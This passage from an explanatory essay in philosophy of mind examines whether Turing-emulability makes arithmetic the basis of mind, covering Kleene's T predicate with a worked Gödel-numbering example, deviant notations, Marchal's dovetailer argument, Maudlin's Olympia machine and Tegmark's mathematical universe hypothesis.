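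Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on causal organisation, any system that really has the same organisation as a conscious brain is conscious. Some simulations might have that organisation and others would not, so the word "simulation", they write, "does not decide the matter". They hold that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious should explain what it lacks. They admit that their proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they do not claim that today's computers have the right organisation.

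They also leave open at which scale we should look for it. A computer that simulates a brain has one organisation in its circuits and another among its program's variables. According to integrated information theory, only the scale with the highest Φ counts. Kanai and Ma think more than one scale might count, so the program could be conscious even if the circuits, considered by themselves, are not.

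### The premise each side adds

Everyone in this dispute can accept both the original thesis and the bold thesis, as Searle in effect did. They can agree that a perfect simulation is possible and still disagree about whether it would have a mind. To reach a conclusion about minds, each side needs a further premise that neither thesis supplies.

| Position | Extra premise | Would a computer that behaves like Maria have a mind? |
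|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is enough (Block's target) | To have a mind is to be able to behave in the right ways. | Yes |
| Functionalism (Chalmers) | The right causal organisation brings a mind with it. | Yes, if it also has her organisation |
| Searle | Minds depend on causal powers of the brain that no program provides by itself. | Not just by running the program |
| Lerchner | Computation exists only for an interpreter, and experience depends on physical make-up. | Not just by running the program |
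| Integrated information theory | Consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts act together as a whole. | It would not be conscious if it ran on an ordinary computer |
| Kanai and Ma | If consciousness is computational, it depends on organisation that a system has whatever labels we use. | It would be conscious if it had that organisation |

Chandaria and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that current language models can be conscious. Their statistical model combines evidence about a system with the weight someone gives to each kind of theory of consciousness. The results ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on the choice of theory as on how the evidence is read.

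## If a mind is Turing-emulable, is arithmetic the basis of mind?

Suppose Maria is Turing-emulable, so some program would behave as she does. Logicians showed in the 1930s how to express anything a program does as a statement about whole numbers. Her behaviour could therefore be described in arithmetic, but this alone doesn't show that arithmetic is the basis of her mind.

Calling arithmetic the basis of mind could mean that the mind is made of arithmetic, that arithmetic explains the mind, or only that arithmetic can describe the mind, as a score describes a song. Emulability supports only the claim about description, and strictly speaking only for Maria's behaviour.

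### Turning a computation into arithmetic

The description relies on Gödel's method of turning symbols into numbers, which Church also used. We can apply it to the first section's machine, which adds one stroke to a row. The machine has one working state, A. If it scans a stroke, it moves right, and if it scans a blank, it prints a stroke and stops.

We first encode the machine's table as a number. Let state A be 1 and Stop be 2, let a stroke be 1 and a blank be 2, and let moving right be 1 and printing be 2. If we write each line in the order state, scanned square, action and next state, the first line is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the second is 1, 2, 2, 2. We use these as exponents of the first four primes, which gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 for the first line and 2 × 3² × 5² × 7² = 22,050 for the second. We then use those two numbers as exponents of 2 and 3 to get a single number for the whole table,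 *e* = 2²¹⁰ × 3²²⁰⁵⁰, which has 10,584 digits. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, so we can recover the table from *e*.

Next, we give a number to each situation the machine goes through. For this machine, the number only needs to record the state, the position of the scanned square and the number of strokes in the row. If the machine starts with one stroke, it goes through three situations.

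| Situation | State, square, strokes | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 |
| After moving right | 1, 2, 1 | 2 × 3² × 5 = 90 |
| After printing and stopping | 2, 2, 2 | 2² × 3² × 5² = 900 |

Moving right multiplies the code by 3, and printing and stopping multiplies it by 10. The complete run is a list of three numbers, so it also has a code, *z* = 2³⁰ × 3⁹⁰ × 5⁹⁰⁰, which has 682 digits.

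Kleene's statement T(*e*, *x*, *z*) is true when *z* is the code of a complete run of machine *e* on the input *x*. To check it, we split *z* into its situations and check that the run starts correctly with *x* strokes, each situation follows from the one before by a line of the table, and the machine stops at the end. U(*z*) is the result of the run. In our example, the last situation is 900, which is divisible by 5 twice, so U(*z*) = 2. "Machine *e*, given 1, produces 2" therefore becomes "there is a *z* such that T(*e*, 1, *z*) holds and U(*z*) = 2".

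As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains, Kleene proved in 1936 that every Turing-computable function has this form, with the same T and U and only *e* changing. T and U are primitive recursive, so the search for *z* is the only one that might never end. It never ends if the machine never halts, because then no such *z* exists. Gödel had shown how to write conditions like T using only addition, multiplication and logical words, so these are ordinary statements of arithmetic.

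If *x* encodes everything Maria has experienced so far and *y* encodes her next action, a statement of the same form means that her program would respond to *x* with *y*. But we can't work out from arithmetic which *e* is Maria's. Someone would have to study her to find out. No single number is the right one, because every computable function has infinitely many. Anyone can keep adding steps to a program that don't change its output, such as adding 1 and then subtracting it.

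Arithmetic also goes far beyond computation. "Machine *e* halts on every input" means that for every *x* there is a *z* such that T(*e*, *x*, *z*), and no Turing machine can settle all statements like this. Kleene proved in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* that, for any fixed pattern of "for every" and "there is", some conditions on numbers can't be put in that form. Maria's behaviour would need only the simplest pattern, with one "there is".

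### Numbers have no special role

The translation works just as well in the other direction. We can write whole numbers as strings of the letters a, b and c, with a for 1, b for 2, c for 3, aa for 4, ab for 5 and so on. Adding 1 is then a rule for changing letters, which turns ac (6) into ba (7). Church wrote numbers as λ-terms, so that adding 1 became substitution. People have also built a universal Turing machine out of patterns in the Game of Life, so the Game of Life can do arithmetic too.

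So we can translate any arithmetical description of Maria's program into one in terms of strings, λ-terms or the on and off cells of the Game of Life. If translating her program into arithmetic showed that arithmetic is the basis of her mind, translating it into the Game of Life would show that the Game of Life is, and translating arithmetic into the Game of Life would show that the Game of Life is the basis of arithmetic.

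The claim that the basis of mind is the computation all these descriptions share is computationalism. It needs evidence about brains, and it gives numbers no special place.

### The function depends on the notation

Even the claim that a machine does arithmetic depends on a choice of notation. The logician Stewart Shapiro argued in 1982 that machines and clerks handle only marks that stand for numbers, never the numbers themselves. Strictly speaking, they compute functions of strings, which we can read as functions of numbers once we have a notation that assigns numbers to the strings.

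*Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (Rescorla, 2007) describes a machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape. If three strokes mean 3, the machine turns 3 into 6. Some textbooks write *n* as *n* + 1 strokes, so that 0 has a stroke too. Four strokes then mean 3, and the machine produces eight strokes, which mean 7. Others use the extra stroke only for inputs, so the eight strokes mean 8. The same machine computes 2*n*, 2*n* + 1 or 2*n* + 2, depending on the notation.

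Stranger notations can make the halting function look computable. Suppose we number the Turing machines from 0 and start each on a blank tape. We let the even numerals stand for the machines that halt, in order, and the odd numerals for those that don't. If the first three machines that halt were 2, 3 and 7, the numerals 0, 2 and 4 would stand for them.

| Numeral in the new notation | Number it stands for | Does that machine halt? |
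|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 7 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | No |

Suppose a notation gives every number exactly one numeral, and a machine's numeral is even exactly when the machine halts. We could then find out whether a machine halts by checking whether its numeral is even. Copeland and Proudfoot (2003) describe several tricks of this sort in *Deviant Encodings*. According to *Regularity Preserving but not Reflecting Encodings* (2015), with a suitable encoding even finite automata can simulate every Turing machine that always answers yes or no.

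The trick works because the notation already contains the answers. To find out whether machine 4 halts, we first have to write 4 in the new notation, and we can't do that without knowing whether machine 4 halts.

Shapiro counts a notation as acceptable if a machine can turn the numeral for any number into the numeral for the next one. Ordinary decimals and Roman numerals both pass this test. In the new notation, the numeral after 2 is 5, because 2 stands for 3 and 5 stands for 4. If a machine could always find the next numeral, it could count from 0 up to any number and then check whether the numeral is even. That would solve the halting problem, which no machine can do, so the notation fails the test. *Relatively acceptable notation* (2022) describes a notation as a copy, made out of strings, of the sequence of numbers.

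Rescorla accepts Church's thesis but argues that Turing's analysis of computability is circular. He says that to exclude deviant notations, we have to require that people can compute which number each numeral stands for, which uses the idea we are analysing. Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010). They attribute to him the further thesis that a clerk who writes numbers as rows of strokes can do any numerical work that a clerk can do in another notation.

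Shapiro's test seems to avoid most of the circularity, because it requires only a computation on strings, which Turing had already analysed. One still has to explain why finding the next number should be the test. *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (2022) answers that people mainly use numbers for counting and ordering, and that both depend on going from one number to the next.

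Whoever is right, the physical facts don't determine which numbers a machine's states represent, just as they don't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. Shapiro also proved that a function is computable in every notation only if, apart from finitely many inputs, it always gives the same output or leaves its input unchanged, so even adding 1 is not computable in every notation.

### Describing is not constituting

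The square of a planet's year, in Earth years, equals the cube of its average distance from the sun, in multiples of Earth's distance. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the sun as Earth is, and the cube of 1.524 is about 3.54, so a Martian year lasts about 1.88 Earth years. A computer can also predict Mars's position on a given date, and by Kleene's theorem "the program predicts this position" is a statement about whole numbers. But Mars is made of rock, and gravity keeps it in orbit.

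If the bold physical thesis is true, stomachs and storms have such descriptions too, so having one can't be what makes something a mind.

Arithmetic also fails to explain behaviour. We can explain why Maria refused the soup by saying that she is allergic to celery, but not by saying that there is a number *z* with the right properties, because a similar statement would be true whatever she had done. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers separates two claims about computation, that the right kind is enough for having a mind and that it provides a general way to explain thought and behaviour. Neither claim follows from emulability, and neither is about numbers in particular.

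People make the same mistake in reverse when they argue that a language model can't think because it is "only arithmetic". The program does consist of multiplications and additions, but if the bold thesis is true, a clerk could also work out what Maria's neurons will do by multiplying and adding, and Maria thinks. A chip moves electric charge, just as a neuron moves ions. We say that the computer does arithmetic, whereas arithmetic only describes Maria, because engineers designed the chip so that we can read its charges as numbers. That design doesn't tell us whether the whole system thinks. Searle and Lerchner may still be right that programs can't think, but their arguments use other premises.

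### Marchal's argument

The strongest argument for giving arithmetic a deeper role is in Marchal's *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004), and it doesn't depend on translating programs into numbers. It starts from three assumptions. Marchal doesn't claim that they are true, only that we should take their consequences seriously.

- **Yes, doctor.** A doctor could replace Maria's brain with a digital device without any change in her experience, if the device copied the brain in enough detail. Marchal thinks that nobody could know how much detail is enough.
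- **The Church-Turing thesis.** Marchal uses the version that all universal digital machines compute the same functions and can simulate one another.
- **Arithmetical realism.** Statements such as "there is no largest prime" or "this machine halts" are true or false whatever anyone thinks, and would be so even without a physical universe. This is weaker than saying that only numbers exist.

He then argues in eight steps, which we can tell with Maria as the traveller.

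1. A scanner in Brussels records Maria in full detail and destroys her body, and a machine in Helsinki rebuilds her from the data. Maria survives, because this is just another digital replacement.
2. If the data wait for a year before the machine rebuilds her, she notices nothing. The diary she carries is the same as it would have been without the delay.
3. Now two machines rebuild her, one in Washington and one in Moscow. Each copy's diary mentions only one city. Maria can know everything about the experiment beforehand and still be unable to predict which city she will find herself in. It seems reasonable to give each a probability of ½.
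4. A delay in one of the cities doesn't change the probabilities, because she wouldn't notice it.
5. The same holds if the scanner leaves her alive in Brussels while a machine builds a copy in Amsterdam. She should expect each city with probability ½.
6. It makes no difference if a computer simulates both Maria and the city, as long as the simulation is detailed enough.
7. Suppose that somewhere in the universe a computer runs every possible program for ever. Many of these programs go through Maria's present state and then continue in different ways. What she should expect next depends on all these continuations. If she lets go of a pen, it will fall only if it falls in most of them. The laws of physics that she observes are therefore statistics about programs.
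8. The computer in step 7 does not have to exist physically.

Marchal's "universal dovetailer" is a program that runs all programs by alternating between them. It does one step of the first program, then one step of the second and another of the first, and so on, adding new programs as it goes, so it eventually reaches every step of every program. If it ran them one at a time, it would get stuck on the first one that never halts, and no machine can tell in advance exactly which programs halt.

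Someone who accepts the first seven steps can still say that our universe is too small or too short-lived for such a computer. The argument would then leave ordinary physics unchanged. Step 8 is meant to rule out this objection. If it works, the truths of arithmetic already contain all the computations, and both Maria's mind and the physical world she observes depend on them.

### Maudlin's machine

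Marchal had an argument for step 8 in 1988, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin independently found a similar one. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that these three claims can't all be true:

- Running a certain program on a certain tape is enough to produce a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing is conscious unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
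- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so an object that does nothing and affects nothing makes no difference.

Suppose a clockwork machine called Klara has a toothache whenever it runs the right program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. We record one run and rearrange the troughs in the order Klara visits them. Where Klara returns to a trough, we add a second one and connect the two with a pipe, so they always hold the same symbol.

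We now build a second machine, Olympia, which is just an arm that moves along the row once, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. It would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained, so its computation is trivial and Olympia has no toothache.

Maudlin then adds a copy of Klara for every step, each stopped in the state Klara had reached at that step, with a block of wood jamming its gears. Every trough gets a float. If a trough held something different from the recorded run, its float would pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over. Olympia would now respond correctly to any tape, so it is running Klara's program and should have a toothache. But on the recorded tape no block comes out and no copy moves. The arm goes along the row as before, so the toothache would have to come from machinery that stands still.

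The problem gets worse if we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. The copies would now jam if anything released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should disappear. Maudlin finds this absurd. He compares it to removing pins that the ball never goes near in a pinball machine, which changes how the ball would have rolled from a different start but not how it actually rolls.

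Maudlin concludes that running a program can't be enough for consciousness. He still thinks a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, and he rejects arguments that rely on how odd such materials seem. Marchal keeps the claim that the right program is enough and gives up the claim that consciousness depends on physical activity. In his view, a toothache corresponds to a type of computation, which exists in arithmetic whether or not any machine runs it.

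*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish 2016) describes Marchal's own version. An artificial brain consists of units in a glass plate that signal to one another with light. Someone films it at work, cuts some of the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that every unit lights up as before. The plate now does nothing, so we can remove it and then switch off the projector's lamp, which leaves only a strip of film running through a machine. Since motion is relative, a person walking past a motionless film should be equivalent, so whether the film is conscious would depend on whether somebody is walking past it.

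### Replies to step 8

Maloney (1999), in an online discussion with Marchal, answered that the inactive parts belong to the physical structure that computes, because they determine which program it is running. Marchal asked how an inactive part could be necessary for an experience during a single run. Maloney's answer is more convincing for intelligence than for pain. Whether someone is intelligent depends partly on what she would do in other circumstances, as Maudlin accepts, but a toothache seems to depend only on what happens while it lasts.

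Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replied that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations. If consciousness depends on what actually happens, what the stationary copies would have done may not matter. But a computationalist who accepts this reply has to explain why the arm on its own does not have a toothache.

According to Standish, the philosopher Colin Klein objected that Olympia is really a machine with an oracle, because it looks up results that another computation has already produced. Consciousness might need the original kind of computation. This objection seems to be on the right track, because Klara's parts push one another from each state to the next, whereas Olympia's arm only moves along a row that somebody arranged in advance. Anyone who thinks, like Chalmers, that a mind depends on causal organisation can say that Klara has the right organisation and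 Olympia does not, even though both count as running the same program. Maudlin ends up close to this position, since he thinks computational structure might be necessary for a mind, provided that the physical activity itself supports it.

If that is correct, step 8 fails. Maudlin's argument shows that consciousness can't depend on the program alone, but Marchal needs it to show that physical activity is irrelevant. Computationalists still face this problem, which Campero and colleagues include among 14 current objections to consciousness in digital systems.

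Standish adds that if quantum mechanics describes many parallel worlds, the copies of Klara that stand still in our world move in others, so they aren't inactive. But he argues that this doesn't help Marchal's opponents, because such a collection of worlds would be large enough to contain every possible human experience, and step 7 would then apply. He also finds a weak point in the film argument, since the film exists only because a real computation took place earlier, and the experience might belong to that computation.

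### The other premises

Marchal's argument therefore needs much more than Turing-emulability, which concerns only behaviour.

| Premise | What it does in the argument | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maria survives a digital replacement | It lets copies and simulations count as Maria | The device might behave like her without her experience, or be conscious without being her |
| The Church-Turing thesis | It lets one machine run every program | Few people dispute it, but Turing's universal machine already runs every Turing machine program |
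| Maria should have definite expectations about her copies | It turns facts about copies into probabilities | She knows all the facts beforehand, so there may be nothing for her to be uncertain about |
| Arithmetical realism | It provides the computations without a computer | Arithmetic might be a useful fiction, or its truths might not be events |
| Physical activity is irrelevant | It removes the need to run the programs | Causal organisation might matter |
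| The statistics agree with physics | It lets the argument account for the world we see | Nobody has derived the known laws of physics from them |

Realism about arithmetic sounds harmless, since most mathematicians would say there was no largest prime before anyone existed. If Maria's program would halt on some input, a realist accepts that some *z* satisfies T(*e*, *x*, *z*), even if nobody ever runs the program. But *z* is a number, and numbers don't change. The factors of our 682-digit number record how a machine added one stroke, but having those factors doesn't make a stroke appear anywhere. To get Maria's experience from a number, we have to assume that a record with the right structure is enough, even if the process it records never happens. Marchal relies on step 8 to justify this assumption.

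The premise about expectations is problematic because infinitely many computations go through Maria's present state, and proportions in an infinite collection depend on the order in which we count. Half of the whole numbers are even if we list them in order, but only a third are if we repeatedly list two odd numbers and then one even number. Maria's pen falls in some programs and turns into a bird in others, and we need some reason to say that the second kind is rare.

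Standish suggests giving each program a weight that halves with every additional binary digit in its length, so that short programs count most. *Law without law*, which also starts from an observer's state instead of a physical world, adopts a related rule as its one postulate. Marchal hopes to avoid choosing a rule. He studies what a consistent machine can prove about itself and argues that this yields a logic resembling that of quantum mechanics. He regards the comparison as a way to test his assumptions and thinks it gives them some early support. The resemblance is still far from a physical prediction, such as how fast a pen falls.

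Even if all these premises are true, arithmetic wouldn't be the only possible basis of mind. Standish concludes that physics would follow from the properties of universal computation, which "any sufficiently rich system, such as integer arithmetic" would determine. The strings of letters or the Game of Life would serve equally well.

### Tegmark's mathematical universe

In 2007 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that the physical world is a mathematical structure, meaning a collection of abstract objects with relations between them. One example is the whole numbers with the relation "comes next after".

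Tegmark assumes that there is a world that doesn't depend on people. He argues that a complete description of it couldn't use words that only make sense to people, such as "particle" or "red". Without such words, the description contains only objects and their relations, which is a mathematical structure. He concludes that if nothing distinguishes the world from that structure, they are the same thing, and he calls this the mathematical universe hypothesis. He also holds that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense as ours. His narrower computable universe hypothesis allows only structures whose relations a computer can work out in a finite number of steps. He acknowledges that nearly all successful theories in physics conflict with this narrower hypothesis, because they use continuous quantities.

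| | Marchal | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Maria would survive with a digital brain | The world doesn't depend on people |
| What exists | At least the truths of arithmetic | All mathematical structures, or all computable ones |
| What the physical world is | A pattern in what observers should expect across all computations | One of these structures |
| What a mind is | Something associated with a type of computation | A complicated part of a structure |

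Tegmark's hypotheses and the claim that Maria is Turing-emulable are largely independent. She could be emulable in a world made of ordinary matter. The broader hypothesis could be true even if her brain were a hypercomputer, since it allows uncomputable structures. The computable universe hypothesis is closer to the bold physical thesis, but it is about what the universe is, whereas the bold thesis is about what a computer could simulate. Tegmark also treats arithmetic as only one structure among many.

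The doubtful step is from a complete mathematical description of the world to the claim that the world is mathematical. One can accept that a full description of Mars would consist entirely of relations and still think there is also a planet that fits the description. Tegmark would answer that if the description leaves nothing out, there is nothing else for the planet to be. This argument is better than the one from Kleene's theorem because it claims that the description is complete, not just that it exists. But it assumes that there is nothing to describe except relations. Anyone who thinks the taste of chocolate is more than a set of relations will reject that assumption, and results about computability don't settle whether they are right.
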